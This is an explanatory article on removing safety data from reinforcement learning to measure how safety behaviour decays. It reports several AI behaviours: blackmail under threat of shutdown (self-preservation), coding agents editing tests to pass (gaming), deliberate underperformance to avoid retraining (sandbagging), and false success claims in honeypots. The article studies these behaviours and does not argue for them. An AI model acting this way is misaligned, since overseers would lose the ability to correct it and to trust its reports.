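# Removing safety data from reinforcement learning to measure how safety behaviour decays

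## What safety data does in post-training and why researchers remove it

Developers first train a large language model to predict text from a very large collection of documents. They then train it further, in a stage called post-training, to be an assistant that answers questions, writes code and uses tools. During training, most developers add *safety data*, which consists of prompts, demonstrations or rewards meant to teach the model to refuse harmful requests and act ethically. Safety data is usually a small share of the training data, which includes far more mathematics, programming and general conversation.

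An *ablation* is an experiment that removes one ingredient, keeps the rest the same and compares the results. To ablate safety data, researchers remove it from reinforcement learning (RL), usually the last stage of training, continue training on everything else, and measure whether the model still refuses what it used to refuse. They look for *decay*, a fall in a safety measure from its value at the checkpoint (the saved copy of the model) where safety data stopped. A gap between two finished models is weaker evidence of decay. In the ablations of *SAVeR²* (2026), a method for safety RL on reasoning models, removing the reward for non-malicious answers reduced safety more than removing any other component. So the reward helped the model learn safe behaviour, but a model that had already learned it might have kept it without the reward.

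### Where safety data enters training

In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from those before it, across trillions of tokens of text. Safety work at this stage is mostly filtering. Before training its model Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, Reflection, a company that publishes its models' weights, removed sexual content and sensitive personal information (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Developers can also add text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues (2026) gave extra weight to documents that portray AI systems behaving well, and the resulting models were better aligned than models that had only post-training.

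*Midtraining* comes between general pretraining and post-training. It keeps the same prediction task as pretraining but uses a smaller, chosen set of documents. Tice and colleagues got most of their benefit from adding documents only in this stage, the last 10% of base-model training. In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had the base model write its own training material from a pool of safety and general prompts, about a quarter of them unsafe. For each prompt, the model wrote a document setting out the goal, the relevant knowledge and the possible consequences, followed by a reasoned answer. On the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open-weight model, this cut the share of harmful or adversarial prompts that get a harmful answer (the attack success rate) from 34.1% to 6.6% before any post-training. Anthropic has proposed a related stage, model spec midtraining,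 to shape how a model generalises from the demonstrations it sees later.

Those demonstrations belong to *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which the model imitates example conversations. To make its safety examples, Reflection gave a model the company's safety policy and had it write several candidate answers to each request. A judge (another language model) removed answers that helped with harm or refused harmless requests. A further model then rewrote the reasoning in the remaining answers so that it read as deliberation rather than recitation of the policy. The policy was left out during training, so the model being trained had to produce the reasoning without it. These examples made up 1.62% of the conversations and 0.18% of the tokens in the SFT set for Beam's alignment training.

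Such a small share can have a large effect. In June 2026 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind took pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, ran SFT on the usual Gemini mixture, and compared the results with the released models. Scores on the safety tests were very close, which suggests that RL had added little. The team did not want to extend the claim to other model families, and Reflection had more mixed results with Beam, where the SFT checkpoint predicted which behaviours would be present later but RL could greatly change how common they were.

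Between SFT and RL, some recipes use preference tuning, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse responses to the same prompt. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, a study of the open model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, found that safety-related values rose during SFT and fell during preference tuning, mostly because the model refused less.

*Reinforcement learning* comes last. NVIDIA's recipe in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) puts safety into a single RL stage alongside terminal use, software engineering, search, maths, chat and several other kinds of task. Reflection instead trained one copy of Beam on capabilities and another, the alignment teacher, on conduct. Safety made up 5% of the alignment teacher's RL mixture (the set of tasks and reward sources, in fixed proportions). Reflection then trained a single model to match both copies.

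### What one RL update does

The common method today is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model samples a group of answers to one prompt (sixteen for Nemotron 3 Ultra), and a program or a judge scores each answer. The trainer compares each score with the group's average and adjusts the weights so that above-average answers become more likely and below-average ones less likely. It then repeats this with other prompts.

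The made-up prompts below show how the scoring works. The maths rule comes from *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), which used it for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where the model receives a reward only when a check confirms that its answer is correct. The safety rule is Beam's.

| Prompt | Response | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| What is the remainder when 1,024 is divided by 7? | 2 | 1 |
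| | Any other number | 0 |
| Write a text message that poses as my grandmother's bank and asks for her card number. | Refuses, or turns to a safe alternative | 1 |
| | Writes the message | 0 |
| How can my grandmother spot a text message that only poses as her bank? | Explains | 1 |
| | Refuses | 0 |

The harmless question about the grandmother also counts as safety data. In early runs for *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025), a model trained only on harmful prompts with a safety reward quickly earned nearly all the available reward, but its answers got shorter and it began to refuse harmless requests. Reflection used one harmless prompt for every five harmful ones.

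Removing safety data deletes both grandmother prompts and the judge that scores them, but keeps the arithmetic. The model then never answers a request to defraud someone during training, and no reward depends on how it would handle one. The harmless lookalikes are also gone, so needless refusals can change as freely as justified ones.

If all sixteen answers to one of these prompts are refusals, they all score 1, none is above average, and GRPO makes no update from that prompt. Much of the safety data therefore has no effect most of the time in a model that already behaves well. Reflection dropped safety tasks that the SFT checkpoint already handled reliably, to spend the run on those it did not. Such tasks start to matter again when the model refuses less reliably. A few of the sixteen answers then fail, the scores differ, and the update pushes refusal back up. If safety data helps maintain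 safe behaviour, it probably does so in this way.

### The KL penalty and catastrophic forgetting

Many RL recipes penalise the model for moving far from its starting point. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the model from before the stage began, called the reference model. For each sampled answer, the trainer compares the probabilities that the two models assign to it and subtracts from the reward an amount that grows with the difference. This amount is called the *KL penalty*, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A larger coefficient on the penalty keeps the model closer to its starting point but leaves it less room to increase its reward. In an ablation that removes the harmful prompts, the penalty no longer measures changes in refusals, because the trainer compares the two models only on answers to prompts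 in the mixture. The penalty can still protect refusals indirectly by limiting how far the weights move.

Without precautions, neural networks are prone to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training on a new task damages performance on an old one. This happens because both tasks use the same weights and the new objective doesn't penalize the damage. A common precaution is replay, which mixes some of the old data into the new training. Zhao and colleagues start from the observation that safety can degrade in the same way when later training no longer includes safety data.

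Forgetting is not inevitable, though. From 26% to 52% of the way through, Beam's capability run used only mathematics, science and competitive programming, and from 52% to 65% it used only software engineering. The *Beam Model Technical Report* records that software-engineering scores held steady through the first phase and that science and coding scores did not fall in the second. It is doubtful how far this applies to safety. Competitive programming and software engineering draw on much the same skills, so practising one partly practises the other, whereas a coding task gives very little practice at declining to write a phishing message.

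### Drift or selection

If ethical behaviour declines after researchers remove the safety data, there could be two explanations. One is *passive drift*, in which the disposition changes as a side effect of weight changes made for other reasons, although the reward neither favours nor penalises it. The other is *selection against a value*, in which responses that lack the value earn more reward, so training removes it. For example, a coding agent that edits the tests in order to pass them earns the reward for a correct solution, while an honest agent that fails earns nothing. Unless researchers penalise the edit, the remaining reward selects against honesty.

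Reflection worked out a simple equation for selection, borrowed from population genetics. Let $\pi$ be the share of sampled answers that show some behaviour, and let $g$ be the reward advantage of those answers over the others, in standard deviations within the group. Scores in GRPO are relative to the group average, so answers with the behaviour have a mean advantage of $(1-\pi)g$ and answers without it $-\pi g$. Each kind of answer moves the model in proportion to how often it occurs times its advantage. That gives a push of $\pi(1-\pi)g$ towards the behaviour and an equal push away from its absence, so the log-odds of the behaviour, $L = \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$, change at the rate

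$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\, g\,\pi(1-\pi),$$

where $\kappa\eta$ is a constant of the training recipe. Behaviours with positive $g$ spread, those with negative $g$ die out, and those with $g$ near zero stay roughly as common as they were after SFT. Reflection fitted the constant on one run. A companion equation for the reward itself then predicted the gains across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79, against 0.46 for a simpler predictor based on the best of several samples. With the same constant, the behaviour equation also forecast whether particular bad habits would grow or shrink under different rewards.

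The factor $\pi(1-\pi)$ in the equation is 0.25 when half the answers show a behaviour and about 0.01 when 99% do, so selection against a nearly universal behaviour starts some 25 times more slowly, on the log-odds scale, than selection against an evenly split one. A short experiment could therefore find no decay even though selection had begun. The equation also covers only behaviours that appear in the samples. Once the harmful prompts are removed, refusals of harmful requests no longer appear, so the reward can affect them only indirectly. For example, refusing the arithmetic question earns 0, which selects against refusing in general, and some of that effect may spill over to requests the model ought to refuse. In practice, drift and selection can be hard to tell apart.

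Distinguishing drift from damage caused by the reward is useful where possible, because the remedies differ. The remedy for drift is occasional practice or a tighter KL penalty. If the reward causes the damage, practice has to counteract it for as long as training lasts, so repairing the reward is the better fix. Reflection repaired its coding reward by giving a correctness score of zero to any solution that its judge flagged as a cheat.

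Safe behaviour may also persist without safety data, in which case continued safety training may be unnecessary. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training Persists Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, trained tool-using agents first on safety and then on helpfulness, and found that the safety training persisted, unlike in earlier work. Persistence may depend on the stage of training at which the model learned safety. When Zhao and colleagues replaced a GRPO mixture that was half safety data with one that contained only general data, the final safety score of an ordinary Qwen3-4B base model was 13.2 points lower. For the same model after safety midtraining, the difference was 1.4 points.

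### Why the answer matters

Capability training is growing quickly. Reflection gathered several million RL tasks for Beam and kept nearly a million of the hardest and cleanest. Its RL training generated more than 100 million attempts over four weeks on about 10,500 processors, and scores were still climbing as it added compute. Safety tasks made up 5% of RL for the alignment teacher, but the domains listed for the capability copy of Beam include none, so safety's share across both copies was below 5%. If safe behaviour needs continued training to last, a developer who doubles the capability training has to enlarge the safety data too; otherwise, the developer can teach safety early and add no more.

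Leaving safety data out of RL would be attractive because training on it can make a model less willing to answer harmless requests. RL on the alignment teacher raised Beam's refusals of harmful requests by 8.3% relative to the SFT model, but lowered its compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%. Merging with the capability copy then partly reversed both changes.

*Teaching Claude Why*, by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), describes capability-focused RL mixtures as "changing and increasing rapidly" and warns that standard safety datasets may no longer generalise as well as they did. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all its harmlessness environments were chats without tools. The model sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional tests where it acted as an agent and faced being shut down. The team attributes this mainly to gaps in the safety training, which let the model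 fall back on expectations about AI from pretraining. This is a failure of coverage rather than decay, but growth in capability training makes both more likely, because new kinds of task create new gaps in coverage and more steps without safety data give the model more time to forget.

Some researchers leave safety data out to keep it from confounding another measurement. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* studies whether documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI affect a model's later conduct. The team ran SFT and RL only on maths, coding and question answering, because safety training could have strengthened or masked the documents' effect. They describe the resulting models as functionally helpful-only, meaning that they had no harmlessness training. Other developers use a similar data mixture without running an experiment. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026)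 describes an RL stage in which every prompt has an answer that a program can check, which excludes requests that need a judge to assess whether the model handled them properly.

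## Choosing what to remove and what to compare it with

Safety data can be hard to remove completely because recipes for general assistants often include harmlessness training in several places: the RL prompts, a term in the reward, the SFT demonstrations and the training of the reward model. A *reward model* is a language model that scores answers. Developers train it on comparisons (pairs of answers to one prompt, with the better one marked) to give the better answer a higher score. An experimenter who removes safety data from one part of the recipe can leave it in the others.

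### What each removal leaves behind

Meta's recipe in *Llama 2* (2023) is old but unusually well documented. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, and tagged the prompts that might draw an unsafe answer. It used the safety score as the reward for answers to those prompts and for any other answer that scored below 0.15 for safety. It used the helpfulness score for everything else.

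If an experimenter deletes the tagged prompts, the 0.15 threshold still applies to all the others, so an unsafe answer to an ordinary question can still receive a low reward, however helpful it is. On Meta's safety test set, the threshold flagged 55% of unsafe answers, and 89% of the answers it flagged were unsafe. Deleting the prompts therefore ends the model's training in refusing but keeps part of the harmlessness reward.

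The experimenter could instead keep the prompts and drop the safety reward model. The helpfulness reward model, which Meta trained partly on safety comparisons, would then score the answers to harmful requests. Its rankings matched those of human annotators on 62.8% of the safety test pairs, against 64.5% for the safety model. This small gap may exaggerate how much of the reward for harmlessness would remain. The preferred answer was safe and the other unsafe in only 18% of Meta's safety comparisons. In the rest, both answers were safe or both were unsafe, and a model could rank many of those pairs correctly by writing quality alone.

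Dropping the safety term does more damage with other rewards. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how answers to safety prompts were rewarded in training GPT-5. Each answer was scored between 0 and 1 for helpfulness, $h$, and for compliance with OpenAI's content policy, $s$, and the reward was the product $h \cdot s$. Suppose a user asks for help with fraud, using made-up scores for illustration. A full answer gets $h=0.9$ and $s=0$, so it earns 0. A refusal that suggests a lawful alternative gets $h=0.6$ and $s=1$, so it earns 0.6. Without $s$, the full answer earns 0.9 and the refusal still earns 0.6, so RL trains the model to help with the fraud.

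Removing harmlessness comparisons from the reward model's training data can have the same effect. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 reward models from small GPT-2 and SmolLM2 language models. They trained each on helpfulness comparisons, harmlessness comparisons or both, using a public dataset that separates the two. The table gives the percentage of test pairs in which the reward model scored the right answer higher, where guessing would give 50%. XSTest is a benchmark that mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that look harmful.

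| Test | Helpfulness comparisons only | Both | Harmlessness comparisons only |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, model should refuse | 11.5 | 86.1 | 98.7 |
| XSTest, model should answer | 91.4 | 63.9 | 5.8 |
| Refusing dangerous requests | 0.2 | 41.6 | 95.8 |
| Do Not Answer | 11.2 | 31.2 | 88.7 |

The reward models trained only on helpfulness score far below 50% wherever refusal is right, because they rate refusals below compliance almost every time. If harmful prompts stay in the RL mixture, such a reward model selects against refusing. The middle column shows the mixed reward model, which remains in place if an experimenter deletes only the harmful prompts. It still rewards harmlessness, but unevenly, as it is reliable on XSTest's harmful requests and poor on Do Not Answer.

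Tanwar and Atanasova also looked for the source of the conflict in the models' neurons. For each objective, they selected the most active 10% of neurons. The helpfulness-trained and harmlessness-trained models shared about half of these, compared with 30% for a random choice. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed model lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks, while switching off the neurons tied only to harmlessness lowered it by about 1 point on each. When the researchers copied activity into the shared neurons from each single-objective model in turn, scores on harmlessness tasks tended to move in opposite directions, but there was little sign of this on helpfulness tasks.

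The overlap is a problem for ablations because a reward model retrained without harmlessness comparisons will also score ordinary answers differently, so the experiment changes more than one thing. The difference can be large. On a set of adversarial instruction-following pairs, the harmlessness-trained models scored 74% and the helpfulness-trained ones 23%. These models are small, and the interference may be weaker in large ones. Even so, deleting prompts while holding the reward model fixed is the cleaner experiment, as long as researchers report what the reward model still rewards.

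A reward model trained without any harmlessness comparisons still has values from the pretrained language model it is built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten leading open reward models. Those built on Llama gave higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love". The same difference appeared in the underlying pretrained models, and it persisted when the team trained its own reward models with the same data and settings. Preferring some words to others is very different from a disposition to refuse fraud, so this is only indirect evidence about harmlessness, but it is a good reason to use the same base model on both sides of a comparison.

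Removing the safety demonstrations from SFT changes the model that enters RL. The two runs then begin with different safety scores, so the difference between their final scores combines what the model never learned with what it lost during RL. Removing every demonstration is also hard, because ordinary chat data contains refusals. In *Building Helpful-Only Large Language Models*, Ko, Yang and colleagues (2025) started from WildChat, a collection of 838,000 conversations between users and ChatGPT, in a version that already excluded toxic ones. They still ran a refusal classifier over it and cut each conversation at the first refusal. Dropping only the datasets with "safety" in their names will miss such examples.

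### What fills the gap

Removing the safety data shortens the training run unless something replaces it. Suppose the full run has 1,000 updates and half of them use safety data, as in Zhao and colleagues' GRPO mixture. The experimenter can drop those 500 updates, or replace their safety data with more of the remaining tasks or with neutral chat.

If the experimenter doesn't replace the removed safety data, the run has 500 updates, half as many as the original run. The learning rate also follows a different schedule unless the experimenter adjusts it. If the model stays safe, the shorter training may be the reason.

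Replacing the safety data with more maths and code brings the run back to 1,000 updates but doubles the capability training. That matters if the capability reward selects against a value, as it does when a coding agent earns reward by editing tests, because the ablated model then gets twice as much training against that value. The distortion is smaller when less data is removed. If safety data is 5% of the mixture, replacing it adds only about 5% to the capability training. A developer who stopped using safety data would probably replace it the same way, so this comparison shows the effect of that decision in practice, even where the extra capability training makes it harder to tell what caused the decay.

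Replacing the safety data with neutral chat keeps both the length of the run and the amount of capability training fixed. But chat needs a reward, usually from a reward model, and one that mixes helpfulness with harmlessness brings safety training back in. Chat may also preserve some of the model's manner as an assistant, and refusals with it. If the budget allows, a second run with extra maths and code instead of chat is worth doing. If safety falls by the same amount in both runs, the missing safety data is the likely cause, but if it falls only with extra maths and code, the extra capability training is more likely.

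A baseline needs the same amount of training as the model it is compared with, because RL can change safety scores by itself. OpenAI's study of midtraining found that, outside the training distribution, the effect of the added documents was "trumped by the effect of more RL". If one model had received more RL than another, an experimenter could easily have mistaken the effect of the extra RL for the effect of the documents.

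*Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) uses both a matched and an unmatched comparison. The team mixed a small share of conversations that reward traits such as honesty and openness to correction into an otherwise standard RL run. The matched baseline started from the same checkpoint and had the same amount of RL compute, so the team could attribute the trait-trained model's better results on 44 of 53 benchmarks to the added data. They then fine-tuned on bad medical advice to test how well good behaviour would hold up, but this time compared the trait-trained model with one that had had no RL. The trait-trained model resisted better, especially outside health, but ordinary RL might have given the same protection, and the team says that further work has to separate the two effects.

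Meta's own test of safety data in *Llama 2* has a milder version of this problem. Meta kept the helpfulness data at about 0.9 million samples and added safety data to it, so the models with more safety data also had more data in total.

Two runs with the same number of prompts can use different amounts of compute, because a refusal may take a few sentences while a worked solution to a hard maths problem can run to thousands of tokens. Runs that use equal compute can also change the weights by different amounts. Under GRPO, a model that already refuses reliably gets few updates from safety prompts, whereas a maths problem that it solves half the time produces an update nearly every time. Replacing safety prompts with such problems can therefore move the weights further for the same compute. Experimenters should report the number of updates, the number of generated tokens and the distance from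 the starting model, since no single measure is enough to establish that two runs match.

An experiment can also compare models that had the same amount of safety training. Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with the same architecture, amount of safety training and other post-training data. One version learned to refuse, and the other learned to give the most helpful answer the policy allows. The second was safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe on openly malicious ones. This design can show which kind of safety data works better, but not whether a model needs any, because both versions had some throughout.

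### Starting points and the two-by-two design

Removing safety data can measure either how much the data teaches or how safety behaviour decays, depending on the starting model. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), the method behind the safety training of its early reasoning models, starts with a model trained for helpfulness "without any safety-relevant data", then adds safety data in both SFT and RL. If an experimenter removed that data from both stages, the model would have no taught safety behaviour to lose, so the result would show how much the data teaches. To measure decay, the experimenter has to start with a model that has already learned to behave safely and continue training it without safety data.

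The score at that starting checkpoint is as important as the scores at the end. Suppose a model answers 90% of safety prompts properly when RL begins, a score of 0.90. One copy continues with safety data and ends at 0.95. Another continues without it and ends at 0.84. The gap between them is 0.11, which splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{0.95-0.84}_{\text{gap }=\,0.11}=\underbrace{(0.90-0.84)}_{\text{decay }=\,0.06}+\underbrace{(0.95-0.90)}_{\text{missed improvement }=\,0.05}$$

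Now suppose the model had started at 0.80 and the final scores were the same. The copy without safety data would have improved by 0.04, so there would be no decay at all. The whole gap would be missed improvement, because the other copy improved by 0.15. Had the model started at 0.97, both copies would have got worse, by 0.13 without safety data and 0.02 with it. An experimenter who reports only the final scores cannot tell these three cases apart, although they call for different decisions. (A change of a few hundredths must also exceed the noise between runs before it means anything.)

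The most informative design tests all four combinations of training with or without early safety data (in SFT or before) and with or without safety data in RL. The top row of this table uses the numbers above, and the bottom row adds made-up scores for a model without early safety data.

| | Start of RL | End of RL with safety data | End of RL without safety data |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Early safety data** | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
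| **No early safety data** | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.42 |

The comparisons identify different quantities:

- The fall from 0.90 to 0.84 is the decay.
- In the bottom row, 0.88 against 0.42 shows what RL safety data can teach a model that has had none. It is worth 0.46 there and 0.11 in the top row, so in this example early training replaces most of the need for safety data in RL.
- In the last column, 0.84 against 0.42 shows how much of the early training survives. The advantage was 0.50 at the start and is 0.42 at the end.
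- The change from 0.40 to 0.42 shows what capability training does to safety scores when the model has no taught safety behaviour to lose. If this score had also fallen by 0.06, the decay in the top row might reflect something general, such as a change in writing style that the judge marks down.

The second comparison is harder to interpret when scores are near the top of the scale. A model that scores 0.90 cannot gain 0.46, so safety data in RL will appear to help it less, whatever the data's real effect. Harder test prompts reduce this problem because they leave more room for improvement.

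Zhao and colleagues used this design in their experiment with safety midtraining. Removing safety data from GRPO lowered the midtrained model's final score far less than the ordinary model's, which is good evidence that early safety data reduces the need for later safety data. But both reported drops compare final scores with and without safety data in GRPO. Without the scores at the start of GRPO, we can't tell whether either drop reflects decay, missed improvement or some of each.

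Some published ablations resemble a two-by-two design but remove whole training stages. *Think-Reflect-Revise* (2025) describes a safety method for models that read both images and text. The average safety rate against three jailbreak attacks (prompts built to get round a model's safety training) was 43.9% for the untrained model, 90.2% after SFT alone and 81.6% after RL alone. On the attack where RL alone did worst, it reached 59.5%, compared with 90.5% for SFT alone and 97.0% for both together. Each stage can therefore teach safety on its own, and SFT taught more of it here. The results don't measure decay, because the SFT-only model had no later training during which it could lose safety behaviour. Skipping a stage also removes all its compute, so the runs aren't matched on compute.

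### Omission and reversal

Omitting safety data means that no reward depends on how the model handles harmful requests, whereas reversal rewards the model for complying with them. The two are easy to confuse because developers call the models produced by either method "helpful-only".

An experimenter can accidentally cause a reversal by dropping the safety term while keeping the harmful prompts, or by deleting the harmful prompts but keeping the harmless lookalikes, such as the question about how to spot a fake text message from a bank. In the second case, refusing a lookalike earns 0, so the reward discourages every refusal it still applies to. The model may generalise from this and refuse less often overall.

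Ko and colleagues deliberately went from omitting refusals to penalising them. They removed the preference-tuning pairs in which the chosen answer was a refusal but kept those in which the rejected answer was one, so even the filtered data put some pressure against refusing. They then increased that pressure by writing new refusals and inserting them as rejected answers. The final model's refusal rate was 71.59% lower than that of a model trained on the unfiltered data. This figure cannot be used to estimate the effect of omission alone, because the training data also penalised refusals.

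The helpful-only version of GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) was trained in a similar way. Its developers filtered safety-related requests and refusals out of the post-training data, then trained the model against a reward model to answer every query. It gave misaligned answers 7% of the time on the study's evaluation. The misaligned answers were confined to a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, and the model was not misaligned in general.

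Other helpful-only models behaved worse. In June 2026, researchers examined five: helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and two models derived from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen family. One of the Qwen models, Jinx 32B, often suggested crimes to users and sometimes wished for world domination. Helpful-only Sonnet 4 was misaligned much less often, and when it was, it usually wished for fewer restrictions so that it could help users better. Most of the five endorsed users' delusions, and most kept helping with harmful requests even when a system prompt told them to refuse. Some safety behaviour also remained. Helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 still refused many harmful requests, and both it and Jinx often expressed regret after complying with one.

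The developers of those models had not published their training methods, so the researchers trained their own. They started with versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models that already had harmlessness training, and used SFT and RL to teach them to comply with harmful requests. They mixed in maths problems to preserve general ability. The resulting models showed many of the same side effects and generally became more misaligned as training went on.

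They also ran a control relevant to ablations, in which they replaced the compliance examples with the same amount of benign data. The resulting models rarely complied with harmful requests and showed no egregious misalignment, so the side effects came from training the models to comply, not from fine-tuning as such. The control used only SFT, so it doesn't show what a long RL run on benign tasks would do. In another experiment, the researchers took base models, which had had no post-training, and taught them to follow instructions using only harmless maths examples. Some of these models still often refused harmful requests, so leaving all safety data out of post-training does not guarantee a model that always complies.

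Even under reversal, the side effects depend on how developers teach compliance. The researchers wrote a description of a coherent, well-behaved character that helps with everything. They trained models on questions about this character and, in some runs, on synthetic documents based on it. This reduced the misalignment and the regret, and made the models more willing to refuse when a system prompt asked them to. The models still often endorsed delusions, and the versions trained on documents more often deliberately underperformed on arithmetic tests when told that a high score would lead to retraining.

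## Measuring how much safety behaviour is lost

Safety behaviour includes actions as different as refusing to write a phishing message and honestly reporting a failed test. No single measure covers all of it, so researchers use five main kinds.

| Measure | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of plainly harmful requests | Share of openly harmful requests the model declines | Weakness against disguised requests |
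| Attack success rate | Share of harmful or adversarial prompts that get a harmful answer | Attacks outside the test set |
| Over-refusal | Share of harmless requests the model declines | Harmful answers |
| Honeypot evaluation | Whether the model takes an unethical route to its goal when a scenario offers one | Conduct outside a few scenarios, or when the model suspects no test |
| Questions about values | What the model says it would do, or judges to be right | Gaps between words and actions |

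Testing only plain harmful requests can miss much of the loss in safety behaviour. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, used preference tuning to make three open models safer, then fine-tuned them on ordinary instructions. The average success rate of the AIM jailbreak rose from 2.7% to 43.6%, while success rates for plain harmful requests were generally lower. Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, fell from 27.7% to 17.5%, so a developer who tested only harmless requests would have thought the fine-tuning had improved the models. These changes suggest that the models became less likely to refuse any request, harmful or not.

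Testing each prompt once can also miss rare failures. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 without any jailbreak. In the main benchmark, a judge model flagged no answers as harmful. When the team sampled 100 answers per request, the judge flagged at least one answer for half the requests. If a model fails on 1% of attempts, the chance of at least one failure in 90 attempts is $1-0.99^{90}$, about 60%. The judge's false alarms accumulate too, so some of the increase may not be real. Experimenters should therefore sample the same number of answers at every checkpoint.

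Honeypots test behaviour unrelated to refusals. In one scenario that OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research used, the model faces an impossible software task and can submit a change with a false claim of success. Rewards for coding can reinforce this kind of dishonesty.

Asking a model about its values takes fewer resources than testing it as an agent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses 30 questions about self-interest, each in six wordings, to test whether a model would turn down money, access or autonomy that its task doesn't need. But the model only describes what it would do, so its answers may not predict how it would act as an agent.

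### Why fewer refusals need not mean different values

A model can stop refusing requests and still tell right from wrong. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, located a direction in the internal activity of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct that separates requests the model refuses from requests it answers. Removing that direction cut refusals from 25% to zero, but scores for moral judgement hardly differed (0.73 against 0.75). The separation between refusal and moral judgement may be weaker in other model families, since refusals in Llama drew on a broader range of moral content.

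Kaplan found a similar split after benign fine-tuning. Training on correct medical advice lowered refusals of harmful requests by 19 points in Llama 3.1 8B and by 31 points in Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning switched off. Neither model became detectably more self-interested. However, Kaplan had not planned this comparison, and on Llama the self-interest questions could reliably detect only falls of about 11 points or more.

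Some evidence also links refusals to other dispositions. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compares models from two families with versions altered to remove refusals. It reports that the altered versions made more optimistic decisions and gave longer justifications. The comparison used one task, in Polish, with one assigned role, so the shift may not extend to other settings.

A fall in refusals is therefore good evidence only about refusals. To claim that values changed, researchers also need to see a change in how the model behaves in honeypots or answers questions about values, especially since values and jailbreak resistance can decay at different rates.

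### Comparing checkpoints

The procedure is simple, but every detail has to stay the same throughout:

1. Run all the tests on the starting checkpoint twice. The two sets of results differ only by chance, so the gap between them shows how noisy the tests are.
2. Save checkpoints at regular intervals, such as every 100 updates, and give each one the same prompts, with the same chat template, system prompt, sampling settings and judge.
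3. Do the same for the baseline run that kept its safety data.
4. For each prompt, subtract the starting score from the later score, then average the differences.
5. Keep every answer, so that a better judge can score the whole series later.

Measuring safety behaviour at several checkpoints shows whether its loss has levelled off or is still growing, which a single final score cannot show. This matters most when training selects against a behaviour that appears in nearly every response, because the behaviour declines slowly at first.

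Kaplan ran the double test from step 1 on 40 model configurations. For self-interest, the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in two of them, the number expected by chance. But readings of one unmodified model varied by up to three points between server instances, so the measurements being compared should also come from matching servers.

### How many prompts and training runs

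Suppose a model refuses 98% of harmful prompts at the start, and the experimenter wants to detect a fall to 95%. The usual standard is a test at the 5% significance level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. If each checkpoint gets its own sample of prompts, the number needed per checkpoint is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}=\frac{7.85\,(0.0196+0.0475)}{0.03^2}\approx 585.$$

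The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Detecting a fall of one point, from 98% to 97%, would take about 3,800 prompts. With 100 prompts, the experimenter could reliably detect only a fall of about 10 points. The Python library *evalci* (2026) automates this kind of calculation.

Pairing by prompt reduces the number of prompts needed because some prompts are harder than others at every checkpoint, and subtraction cancels this difficulty. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends pairing in general because it adds statistical power without requiring more data. In the formula, the bracket becomes the share of prompts on which the model changes its response, minus $(p_1-p_2)^2$. If 4% of prompts switch from refusal to compliance and 1% switch back, 428 prompts are enough. If 3% switch to compliance and none switch back, 254 are enough. Rewording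 a question adds less information than writing a new one. Correlation between rewordings multiplied the variance of Kaplan's comparisons by up to three.

These calculations cover only the choice of prompts. Two training runs with identical data and settings can still produce different models, because the random seed affects details such as the order of the examples. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured this variation in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two sets of ordinary instructions, Dolly and Alpaca, after removing safety-related questions. They trained each model on each dataset for five epochs (passes through the data) and repeated each run with five seeds. These runs, together with an experiment in which Llama trained on its own answers, produced 150 checkpoints. They tested the checkpoints on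 the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench and scored each by the share of requests it fulfilled.

Fine-tuning on the original datasets made the models substantially more harmful in every case, but the size of the increase varied. After four epochs on Dolly, the same Llama set-up scored 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed, a gap three times as large as the fall in the example above. Repeated tests of a single model also varied more after fine-tuning than before. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes answers more random, from 0 to 0.7 increased Llama's average harmfulness but had no clear effect on Mistral's. The models were small and trained with SFT, so the spread in a large RL run could be quite different.

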